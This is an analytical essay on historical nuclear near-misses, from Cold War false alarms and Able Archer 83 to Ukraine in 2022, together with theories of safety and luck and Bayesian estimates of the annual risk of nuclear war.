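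In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a telephone call at 2.26 a.m. reporting 220 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from telling Carter when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected anything. Some accounts place these calls during the 1979 alarm, but that one occurred in the morning, not at night, so June 1980 fits better.

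In both cases, a computer error could not make a missile appear on a separate radar, which gave the system a much wider margin than a single human objector would have. Still, such a check takes time, and Brzezinski's minute suggests how little might remain. In 1980, after the training-data alarm, NORAD had changed its rules on the evidence needed for a launch on warning, but fixing one fault did not protect against a different one.

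False alarms are also dangerous because the other side may detect the response to them, such as fighters taking off and crews going on alert, even if radar checks show that the warning was false. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about a mechanism that allowed such incidents. If the Soviet Union had responded with its own alert while American staff were still checking the warning, they might have had some real evidence that seemed to support it.

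On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach Russian radar crews. To them, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind their radars ahead of a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

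This alarm reached the head of state, unlike the one in 1983, but that is a poor measure of how close it came to disaster, because consulting a leader is a long way from ordering a launch. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and within minutes radar operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. A first strike by a single missile made sense only as the prelude to a larger attack, and no further missiles appeared.

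The human part of that chain was less reassuring, since Lewis and colleagues name Yeltsin among the leaders whose drinking worried them. But on the evidence, he would have had to give an extraordinary order during a winter with no crisis, in response to an object that was flying away. Of the alarms in the usual lists, this one probably left the widest margin of safety.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The fear was that, even without an equipment failure, Soviet leaders might mistake the exercise for cover for an attack and strike first.

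Several features of NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise could have led Soviet observers to mistake it for preparation for a real attack. Lewis and colleagues list an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 radio-silent flights, a move by NATO commanders to wartime headquarters, new procedures for releasing weapons, and personnel who referred to bomber flights as nuclear "strikes". On 8 and 9 November, Moscow falsely told its intelligence officers in London by cable that American bases had gone on alert. The chief of the Soviet General Staff may already have moved to a wartime bunker. The planners had included President Reagan in the exercise, but his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had misgivings about how Moscow would interpret this, and Reagan took no part.

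American officials have disagreed over how much this alarmed Soviet leaders. In 1984 the intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers with access to secret material, rejected that judgement, concluding that the Soviet side had been genuinely worried and that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a hair trigger. The board cited unusual Soviet military activity, including an alert of nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. It also praised Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, who had advised against raising the American alert in response. The board thought he had acted on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviet side was. The government declassified the board's review in 2015.

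The historian Simon Miles reached the opposite conclusion in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using the archives of former Warsaw Pact states. He found that Operation RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of a surprise attack, was far from operational in November 1983, so it could hardly have set off a panic. Warsaw Pact intelligence officers had watched NATO's exercises for years, and their reports on the one that November were calm.

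Neither body of evidence fully shows what Soviet leaders were thinking. The board had information about the movements of Soviet forces, but not enough to establish their purpose. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, lists the possible reasons for raising an alert: to prepare a launch, to impress an adversary, or to protect forces that might come under attack. Protecting forces would explain the aircraft as well as preparing a launch would. Miles had documents, but papers from Prague or East Berlin can only partly show what a small group of ageing leaders in Moscow feared.

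Neither side has produced a Soviet order, draft or minute that discusses a first strike that week. To go from unease about an exercise to a pre-emptive war, the Soviets would have had to believe that an attack was imminent, decide to fire first, and carry out the launch procedure. These steps were not fully independent, because fear could have made each of them more likely. But Miles's evidence places most of the Soviet system near the start of that path, and the board's evidence places it only somewhat further along.

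### Ukraine in 2022 and South Asia in 2025

During the Cold War, the fear was that a military exercise would be misread, and governments again face the problem of inferring intentions from words and movements. The American broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks most of these were frightening allusions to Russia's arsenal or gestures without any change in the readiness of its forces.

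He makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, when Russian troops were facing a severe defeat around Kherson, in southern Ukraine. Public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing the ground for a possible nuclear strike to stop the Ukrainian advance.

National Security Desk's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026), a newsletter with an alarmed tone, collects the American testimony. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later confirmed that he had seen "a genuine risk". American intelligence had overheard senior Russian officers discussing when and how they might use a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. On 21 October the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, warned his Russian counterpart that the United States would abandon its restraints in Ukraine if Russia used one. According to the journalist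 Bob Woodward, intelligence analysts put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent.

That last figure, 50%, was conditional on Ukrainian forces encircling and destroying some 30,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro. If the chance of that had been, for illustration, 1 in 5, the overall chance of nuclear use by that route would have been 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 in 10, which is still alarming but much lower than 50%. Russia announced a withdrawal on 9 November and the troops escaped, so nobody learned whether the estimate was right.

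Other barriers remained. Vladimir Putin would have had to give an order, and Russian forces would have had to move warheads from storage to launchers, where American intelligence might have seen them. Washington reported no such movement that autumn. National Security Desk argues that Putin seriously considered a strike and backed down in the face of American resolve. But it concedes that Putin took no part in the intercepted conversations, and that American officials disagreed over whether they reflected a real intention or routine contingency planning. The newsletter also says that Petrov saw hundreds of missiles on his screen, when he saw five, so its more dramatic claims call for caution.

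The danger in 2022 was serious because a nuclear strike could have happened without any mistake. Sensor checks and second opinions offer little protection against a leader who decides that a strike is worth the consequences. However, the immediate danger was more limited, involving the use of one or a few battlefield weapons. A wider war would have been a further step, which neither government wanted.

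The claim about India and Pakistan is weaker. After their four-day conflict in May 2025, President Donald Trump said that his government had stopped what "could have been a bad nuclear war". Perkovich contrasts this with papers that Carnegie commissioned from Indian and Pakistani analysts, who concluded that neither side had made or perceived a nuclear threat. He also observes that leaders sometimes seek political support by relieving the fear of nuclear war. Trump had an obvious interest in saying that he had stopped one.

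The papers do not show that the May 2025 conflict was safe. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, were striking each other's air bases, and a war can escalate without anyone making a threat. During the fighting, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, though the defence minister then denied it had taken place. If the conflict was a near-miss, it was still many steps of escalation away from nuclear use, and nobody has published evidence that either government had begun to prepare for the final steps.

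### A solar storm that missed

In all these cases, people or devices had a chance to prevent catastrophe. On 23 July 2012, only the Earth's position protected it. The sun threw out a huge cloud of magnetised gas, which crossed the Earth's orbit less than a day later, when the Earth was elsewhere in that orbit. The cloud struck STEREO-A, a NASA spacecraft built to observe such eruptions, which survived and measured it.

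When such a cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field and drives currents through long power lines. A storm in March 1989 cut off electricity to about six million people in Quebec for nine hours. The physicist Daniel Baker and colleagues estimated in the journal *Space Weather* in 2013 that the 2012 cloud could have caused a storm at least as strong as the 1859 storm, the most famous on record.

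The sun turns once in about 27 days as seen from the Earth, so the same eruption a week or so earlier would have been aimed at the Earth. If a cloud spreads across 60 of the 360 degrees around the sun, the chance that it covers a planet at a random point on its orbit is 1 in 6. No human judgement or device prevented a hit, so the miss itself is not evidence about the quality of human precautions.

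We also know unusually clearly what would have made the storm hit, because that depends on the Earth's position and not on a captain's decision. The damage it would have done is less certain. In 2008 a report from a workshop of the US National Research Council suggested that an extreme storm could cost more than a trillion dollars in its first year and that full recovery might take four to ten years. In 2012 the body that oversees the reliability of North American power grids thought such a storm more likely to cause widespread blackouts than to destroy many large transformers, in which case recovery would be much faster. So the storm came close to the Earth in a precise sense, but how close civilisation came to catastrophe depends on how well power grids would have withstood it.

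### Two surveys, two verdicts

Applying the test to each case shows that the near-misses varied widely in how close they came to catastrophe. The best-known surveys of nuclear near-misses each find less variation, partly because of how they chose and judged their cases.

Lewis and colleagues looked for incidents in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and misjudgement or misperception nearly led to their use. They left out weapon accidents such as Goldsboro, as well as the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought deliberate hedging rather than misperception had driven that crisis. They described each of their thirteen cases, identified a cause and asked what had prevented nuclear use. They did not score the incidents for closeness, and they invited other interpretations.

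The resulting list is very mixed. It includes B-59, but also the British bomber force, whose crews waited in their cockpits for orders on 27 October 1962 and received none. On the same day an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters chased it while American interceptors carrying nuclear missiles flew out to escort it home. Each interceptor pilot was physically able to fire without anyone else's help. In another case, a British intelligence officer in Moscow received an emergency signal that had been arranged with the double agent Oleg Penkovsky before his capture. The officer guessed that the Soviet authorities had extracted the code, and did not pass the warning on.

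The Israeli case of 1973 barely fits the survey's own rule, because it involved a considered proposal put to the politician responsible for the decision. According to a former government aide, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and she refused.

The main conclusion of the survey *Too Close for Comfort* is only that the probability of inadvertent nuclear use is above zero and higher than most people had thought. Even a few real cases can support that. They are weaker evidence that luck generally prevented disaster, because they were chosen for having nearly ended badly and were not compared with the alarms that staff dismissed without difficulty.

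Tertrais reviewed a broader set of 37 known episodes, 12 of them technical incidents and the rest alleged nuclear crises, and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful.

His larger sample helps correct for the habit of remembering only the frightening stories. But we can learn little about the closest call from the number of incidents that were not close. Thirty-six harmless scares would not have made Savitsky's torpedo any less ready to fire. The outcome may also have influenced the verdict of prudence, since a decision that ended well tends to look careful afterwards. Meir's refusal looks prudent, but Dayan's request came from the same government in the same week.

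The surveys partly describe the same behaviour in different words. When an officer rightly doubts an alarm, Lewis and colleagues call it luck, while Tertrais calls it responsible custodianship. The evidence favours Tertrais on the 1995 rocket, the NORAD alarms and probably Able Archer. It does not favour him on B-59, if Orlov's or Ketov's account is broadly right. It also does not favour him on Goldsboro, where the prudence of the people in charge did not affect whether a stray current reached a switch.

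### What the lists leave out

Both surveys could examine only incidents that had become public, and how much becomes public varies greatly by country. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, and warn against taking this lack of information as a sign of safety. Democracies also keep nuclear information secret. Nautilus Institute's *France* describes a 2008 law that allows the French government to keep documents on the production and handling of nuclear weapons closed permanently.

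Some incidents become known only because another country sees them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. India admitted the mistake after Pakistan reported the crash. If the missile had come down in an Indian desert, outsiders might never have heard of it.

Declassification helps only partly. US agencies compete over what to release, contradict one another, and sometimes reclassify documents they have already opened. Researchers then have to recognise an incident among thousands of routine papers. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, uncovered several incidents in the archives for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and thought they were only a small fraction of the total.

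Even complete access to the records would not reveal every near-miss, because participants leave things out. In December 1962 the commanders of the four submarines drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow that contained nothing about a nuclear order on B-59. A historian who found the draft would have had no reason to look further. The story came out in a newspaper in 1995 and drew wide attention only after a conference in Havana in 2002.

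Other errors go unnoticed for some time. In August 2007 an American bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, while its crew apparently believed the missiles carried no warheads. For about a day and a half, nobody realised that the weapons were missing from their base. An error that someone corrects by chance, or that happens to cause no harm, may leave no record.

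Lists of near-misses can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Witnesses may exaggerate, and journalists prefer stories in which one person saves the world, so some incidents appear closer to disaster than they were. Others are missing altogether. Bennett suggests that a more complete list could set a lower bound on nuclear risk. Such a list can set a lower bound on the number of incidents, but a bound on risk also requires knowing how close each one came.

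## Luck or working safeguards

Lewis and colleagues attribute to luck outcomes that Tertrais attributes to careful officials. Which of them is right determines whether the second premise of the argument from near-misses holds, namely that no dependable safeguard prevented the catastrophe. They disagree partly about the incidents themselves and partly about what counts as luck.

### What makes an outcome lucky

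An outcome is lucky when it depended on something that no one controlled and that could easily have been otherwise. Both conditions are necessary. A sailor who counts on high water isn't lucky when it comes, because although no one controls the tides, they could not easily have been different. A chess player who picks one of two good moves could easily have picked the other, but she isn't lucky either, because she controlled the choice.

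Philosophers disagree about which condition is more basic. On the modal account, an event is lucky if it happens but would not have happened in many situations only slightly different from the real one. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who defends this account, also finds it plausible that people lack control over lucky events, and sees no conflict between the two ideas. Control comes in degrees, and the philosopher Steven Hales draws on a definition that ties a person's degree of control to how often they succeed in doing what they intend.

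Suppose an officer's orders require him to report every alarm to his superiors as genuine, and he refuses. The refusal is under his control but not that of the organisation that runs the weapons, since its rules require the opposite. Whether the organisation was lucky depends on who else might have been on duty. If nine in ten of his colleagues would also have refused, the outcome would probably have been the same with another officer, though not because of the rules. If only one in ten would have refused, the outcome depended on the duty roster, which nobody drew up with that in mind.

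One reason Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm was that he had been trained to expect a massive attack, and the alarm showed only a few missiles. Colleagues with the same training would have had the same reason for doubt, so his doubt was partly a product of the system. But that training would have encouraged him to believe a false alarm that showed hundreds of missiles, as NORAD's did in 1979. The size of the 1983 false alarm was a matter of chance, so a safeguard can work as designed and still succeed because of the kind of error that happens to occur.

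Calling an outcome lucky does not deny credit to the person involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes cases in which we can rightly judge people for something that depended largely on factors beyond their control. Petrov can deserve praise for his judgement even if he was at the console only because of a change of shift, but praising him does not show that the system was reliable.

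A safeguard that works nine times in ten needs little luck to handle a single alarm, but the chance that it handles ten independent alarms without failing is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. A long record without failure therefore requires either much better safeguards or some luck.

### Deterrence and the taboo on use

The most familiar explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used in war for more than eighty years is deterrence, the idea that leaders hold back because they expect retaliation. Its supporters also argue that states take every step to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion because they know how terrible one would be, according to Borrie's summary in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations disarmament research institute.

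Deterrence helps explain why leaders look for a way out of a crisis. In *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sherwin (2020) lists the reasons the crisis ended peacefully, beginning with the fact that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a war. Deterrence explains less about accidents, because the threat of retaliation can't prevent a technical fault. A leader who dreads war has a strong reason to demand more evidence before believing an alarm, but may believe it more readily if they also fear a surprise attack.

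Deterrence also creates some of the danger, because it requires weapons that are ready to fire. Borrie cites Bruce Blair's finding that the need for speed conflicted with precautions against unintended use, most sharply in a crisis.

The guest series on nuclear deterrence at Arms Control Wonk (2013) raises another objection. In 1962 a national leader escalated the crisis even though the risk of nuclear war was plain, which looks like a failure of deterrence. Supporters might reply that deterrence was strained but still worked, though this is hard to test because it would let them count any crisis short of nuclear war as a success. They could more easily defend the narrower claim that deterrence makes deliberate nuclear war less likely.

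Fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that officials had come to see nuclear use as morally unacceptable. The strength of this taboo is uncertain. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a survey study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found that nearly 60 per cent of Americans surveyed approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Survey answers are a poor guide to what a president would do, but these suggest that public disapproval would not reliably restrain a president.

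### Organisations that rarely fail

Another explanation is that the organisations that handle the weapons deserve the credit. In the 1980s Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where people did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. Their explanation, which became known as high-reliability theory, was that leaders in these organisations put safety first and staff trained constantly. People close to a problem also had authority to act on it, and backup equipment and overlapping checks caught individual mistakes.

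High-reliability organisations also look for problems before they do harm. According to *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, near-misses warn them early, and with little loss, of weaknesses that could later cause an accident.

High-reliability theory fits the NORAD alarms well, because comparing separate sensors was a planned check that did not depend on unusual courage or luck. On this view, one part of the system failed in each alarm, but the system as a whole worked.

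### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less optimistic about such systems. He developed the idea of a "normal accident" from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called such accidents normal, though they may be rare, because the design of some systems will produce them from time to time even if nobody is unusually careless.

A normal accident begins with small failures, which are common in any large system and usually harmless. In a complex system, two or more can combine in a way the designers never imagined. This is especially likely when one component does several jobs, because its failure causes trouble in several places at once. The operators face a sequence of events they have never seen and cannot at first understand, and they may make things worse by treating the wrong fault.

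Disaster also requires what Perrow called tight coupling, where there is so little slack between parts of the system that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Looser coupling gives people time to stop and think.

An incident that Sagan found in American records shows the process on a small scale. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The intruder was probably a bear. The alarm also rang at other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no drills, so they thought a war had begun. After Duluth reported the mistake, an officer drove his car onto the runway to stop them.

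The incident was still far from a nuclear exchange, since the pilots would have found no Soviet bombers to shoot at. But no safety planner would have thought to check whether a bear in Minnesota could trigger the launch of armed aircraft in Wisconsin.

Perrow thought that some dangerous systems could be made safer. He believed that air traffic control had improved because better organisation and equipment had made it simpler and less tightly coupled. Nuclear forces are harder to reform in this way, because a quick response is part of their purpose. Governments and experts have long proposed taking weapons off high alert, which would make the system somewhat less tightly coupled. Borrie thinks that this would reduce the risk, but that complex weapon systems could still fail catastrophically at lower alert.

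### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested Perrow's normal accident theory and high-reliability theory on the American nuclear forces. The forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they were well funded and disciplined, had an obvious reason to be careful, and had never started a nuclear war by accident. If normal accidents happened even there, that would be strong evidence against high-reliability theory.

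Sagan tested both theories against the records. If high-reliability theory was right, commanders would put safety first, backups would make the forces safer, and people would learn from their errors. If Perrow was right, safety would compete with other goals, backups would sometimes cause accidents, and people would hide or rewrite their mistakes. Sagan concluded that the records fitted Perrow's theory better.

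Some of the evidence concerns safety competing with other goals. On 26 October 1962, the day after the alarm at Duluth, the Air Force launched a long-range missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, in a test it had planned before the crisis. Crews had since put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, and anyone in Moscow who knew about them might have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. Borrie gives a later example from the 1970s, when the Air Force resisted safety improvements that weapons scientists at Sandia wanted, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

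Sagan found that backups could create dangers of their own. They add parts that can interact, make it harder to see what is happening, and encourage people to take more risks because they feel protected.

His best example comes from Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a large early-warning radar. Commanders worried that if the station fell silent, they would not know whether it had been attacked or had lost its communications. So they kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead, whose crew could report what had happened. On 21 January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base.

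The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bomber's flight was meant to help prevent false alarms, but a nuclear explosion near the base could have caused one, because American commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as they would have expected in a Soviet surprise attack.

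In a warning system, even backups that never break down involve a trade-off between missing real attacks and reporting false ones. Suppose each of two independent sensors would miss a real attack 1 time in 10 and gives a false alarm on 1 night in 100. If a warning from either sensor is enough, the chance of missing an attack falls to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, but the chance of a false alarm on a given night rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 1 in 50. If both must agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of missing an attack rises to almost 1 in 5.

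La Porte objected in 1994 that the theories Sagan had set against each other were not really rivals. La Porte's group had described how some organisations stay safe for long periods, but had never claimed that good management could guarantee safety.

Sagan's evidence is also hard to interpret because it includes dangerous incidents but no accidental war. A follower of Perrow can say that disaster will come in time, which no finite record can refute, while a defender of the safeguards can say that the remaining barriers would have held. The evidence is strong against the belief that elite organisations had removed the hidden faults from their nuclear forces, but weaker on how often such a fault would lead to war. Sagan concluded that the burden of proof should fall on people who expect safe management to last indefinitely, and that they should not rely on "a perfect safety record that never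 really existed".

### The case for luck

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, thinks scholars have neglected luck even though political and military leaders have long acknowledged it. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he defines nuclear luck. Broadly, he counts an escape from an unwanted nuclear explosion as lucky if it did not depend on the practices meant to control the weapons, or if it happened because those practices failed. An officer who prevents a launch by disobeying would be an example.

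This definition includes something that deterrence theory and high-reliability theory leave out, but it may count too much as luck. If most officers would disobey an order to fire on thin evidence, their disobedience is a fairly dependable safeguard, even though it isn't in any manual. A refusal is lucky only if another officer could easily have obeyed.

*The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Pelopidas disputes the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce the fear on which deterrence depends, using unpublished material on how the French experienced and later interpreted the Cuban missile crisis. If they do not, a crisis will not necessarily make leaders more careful, and a government that watched from a distance may learn only that such crises end well.

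Historians of the Cuban crisis have moved closer to his view. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* finds that recent overviews tend to treat the crisis as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe, and no longer as an American victory. Lebow and Pelopidas (2023) use counterfactual analysis in *Facing Nuclear War* to argue that the risk of unintended escalation was higher than people generally assume. Glaeser (2025) points to the loss of political control over forces in the field. Kennedy and Khrushchev may both have wanted peace, but neither could control what a submarine captain did when he could not reach Moscow.

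Luck can be one of several reasons a crisis ends safely. Sherwin attributes the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis to the leaders' wish to avoid war, Kennedy's rejection of military advice to attack Cuba, diplomacy, and luck. He quotes the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who credited the outcome to "plain dumb luck". Deterrence can make crises rarer and safeguards can end most of the alarms within them, but a few incidents still end well by accident.

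People may call an outcome lucky when they have not yet explained it. Many retellings of Petrov's story leave out the three command centres above him, which makes his decision look luckier than it was. To show that an outcome was lucky, a historian has to identify the uncontrolled factor it depended on. In Ketov's account of B-59, that factor was a signals officer blocking a stairway. At Goldsboro, it was whether a stray current reached a switch. Nobody has identified a comparable factor in the NORAD alarms, where the safe outcome depended mostly on designed checks.

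### Whether incidents led to repairs

Defenders of the safeguards also argue that even if some early incidents ended safely by luck, people then fixed the faults. If so, the margin of safety should have grown over time.

Some repairs are well documented. Soviet engineers rewrote the satellite software after the 1983 alarm. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD moved its testing to a separate site so that exercise data could not enter the live system. Washington and Moscow set up a direct hotline within a year of the Cuban crisis. The United States also stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine airborne alert after the crash at Thule.

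The United States was slow to stop flying bombers armed with hydrogen bombs. The 1961 B-52 accident at Goldsboro had shown the danger, and in 1966 another B-52 broke up over Palomares in Spain and dropped four bombs, but the flights continued until a third major accident in 1968. Borrie writes that the United States also kept its ageing Titan missiles in service longer than was safe because they were useful as bargaining chips in arms control talks. In 1980, one exploded in its silo in Arkansas after a technician dropped a tool.

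Repairs also tend to fix only the fault that has just appeared, as NORAD's did before the chip failure of 1980. If Perrow is right, the next serious accident will probably come from a combination of faults that nobody has seen, and each repair adds parts that could contribute to it.

Evidence from NASA suggests that learning from near-misses depends heavily on management. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports research led by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA recorded near-misses better and made more use of them when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Staff were reporting few near-misses in the period when the shuttle Columbia was destroyed in 2003, killing its crew of seven. In related experiments, messages about accountability and the importance of a project led MBA students and NASA managers to examine near-misses more critically.

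NASA can compare thousands of reports and has to explain its failures in public. Nuclear forces work in much greater secrecy, and their staff may fear punishment for admitting a mistake. Petrov was reprimanded for his incomplete log, which gave others little reason to draw attention to an incident. The known repairs show that nuclear organisations can learn from a near-miss, but the record contains too many similar accidents to assume that they usually do.

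### How people read a near-miss

People often reach opposite conclusions about the same near-miss. *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (Plous, 1991) describes three studies in which supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that had not ended in catastrophe. Supporters focused more on the safeguards that had worked and came away reassured, while opponents focused more on the fact that the breakdown had happened at all and came away more worried.

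Two people can reasonably draw different lessons from the same report. Learning that a check worked should make someone feel safer if they expected frequent alarms but distrusted the checks, and less safe if they trusted the checks but thought alarms were rare. Their estimates of the danger would then usually move closer together. Plous's participants moved further apart, which suggests that they were fitting the report to what they already believed.

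Near-misses can also mislead people who have no position to defend. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes a first experiment in which students, NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. All of them read that he had made the same questionable decisions, such as skipping a review to save time, but some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that a fault appeared but chance saved the spacecraft. Participants rated the manager saved by chance about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

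In further experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on the risk of failure, but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group was more likely to drive. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Surviving a risk could justify some increase in confidence. Suppose a driver thinks the chance of failure in each storm is either 1 in 4 or 1 in 20 and considers the two equally likely, so her average estimate is 15 per cent. If the rover survives three storms, she should lower it to about 12 per cent. But if she already knows the chance is 1 in 4, she has no reason to change her estimate for the fourth storm. The mistake Dillon and Tinsley describe is feeling much safer without having learned much about the risk.

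How people interpret a near-miss can determine whether it makes them more or less cautious. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about whether to evacuate before a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season or drill for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near-miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in groups with different levels of expertise.

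Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind a resilient near-miss and the second a vulnerable one. She thinks the difference lies mainly in how bad people imagine the consequences would be, and less in how likely they think the event is. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that mood is another part of the explanation. After reading about a hurricane that had done no harm, people became more optimistic and took fewer precautions, but their general willingness to take risks did not change.

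Results outside the laboratory are less consistent. Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996 that found little sign that people in South Carolina ignored the second because the first had missed them. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, which reviews work on farm injuries, cites some studies in which close calls made farmers more careful and others in which they made them less careful. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a clearer case, in which people who came through the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California without much damage tended to expect little harm from later earthquakes.

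Unlike the participants in these experiments, historians and strategists can spend years with the documents, and colleagues will criticise what they publish. But expertise did not stop NASA staff from judging a manager by a lucky result, so it would be surprising if specialists on nuclear weapons were immune. Tertrais may read an alarm as proof of resilience because he already trusts the safeguards, and Lewis and colleagues may see vulnerability because they already doubt them. Stories about a single rescuer also call for caution, because when people imagine how an accident could have gone differently, they tend to change what a person did and overlook the equipment and the organisation.

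A biased reader can still reach a true conclusion, so none of this shows which side is right about any incident. To judge the evidence better, researchers could describe the barriers in each incident to engineers and officers without revealing how it ended, and ask how likely each barrier was to fail. Their answers would still be estimates, but knowing that the incident ended harmlessly could not influence them.

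## Estimating the chance of nuclear war from near-misses

If engineers and officers could say how likely each barrier was to fail, their answers would help to fill in the simplest formula for the risk of nuclear war:

yearly chance of war ≈ near-misses per year × conversion probability

If a near-miss happens every two years and each has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a nuclear war, the formula gives a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war a year. Historians can count near-misses, though their lists are incomplete. The chance that a near-miss becomes a nuclear war is much harder to estimate, because none has done so since 1945.

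### What a harmless record can show

Suppose historians agree on 12 near-misses in 80 years, or 0.15 a year. Someone who knew nothing else might start from a uniform prior, which treats every conversion probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If that probability were k, the chance that n near-misses all ended harmlessly would be (1 − k)ⁿ, so a long harmless record counts against high values of k. After n harmless near-misses, the mean estimate of k is

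1 / (n + 2)

For 12 near-misses, none of which led to nuclear war, the mean estimate of the chance that a near-miss leads to war is 1/14, or about 7 per cent. Multiplying this by 0.15 near-misses a year gives a yearly chance of war of about 1.1 per cent.

Suppose a newly opened archive doubles the count to 24. Near-misses then come at 0.3 a year, but the mean conversion probability falls to 1/26, so the yearly chance of war is about 1.2 per cent. Even 120 near-misses would give about 1.2 per cent. Each new case raises the estimated rate of near-misses but lowers the estimated chance that one leads to war, and the two effects almost cancel. As the count grows, the estimate approaches 1/80, or 1.25 per cent, which depends only on the number of years without a war.

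The estimate depends more on the starting assumption than on the number of near-misses. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform prior, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. With 12 near-misses, it yields about 0.6 per cent a year, roughly half the uniform prior's estimate. Even with the uniform prior, the 90 per cent range for the yearly chance is about 0.06 to 3 per cent.

Independent evidence about how close each incident came changes the estimate far more. If a study of the barriers put the conversion probability of each of the 12 incidents at 1 in 1,000, the average yearly chance over the 80 years would be 0.015 per cent. If it instead put one incident at 1 in 2 and the other eleven at 1 in 1,000, the figure would be about 0.64 per cent, more than forty times as high. A better account of what happened aboard the submarine B-59 could therefore change the estimate more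 than the discovery of another hundred false alarms that staff dismissed within minutes.

### A ratio from other fields

Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, uses data on other kinds of accidents to estimate the chance that a nuclear near-miss leads to war. In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, he cites industrial research that found between 50 and 100 near-misses for every accident, and about 100 errors for every near-miss. Other surveys he cites put the number of near-misses per accident at 300, 600 or even 3,000. He uses 100 near-misses per accident, assumes that there were many more nuclear near-misses than are known, and concludes that nuclear war was very likely and that we live in an improbable world where it did not happen. Counting epidemics and other dangers, he estimates about one near-miss a year and expects that a global catastrophe could happen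 within 50 to 100 years.

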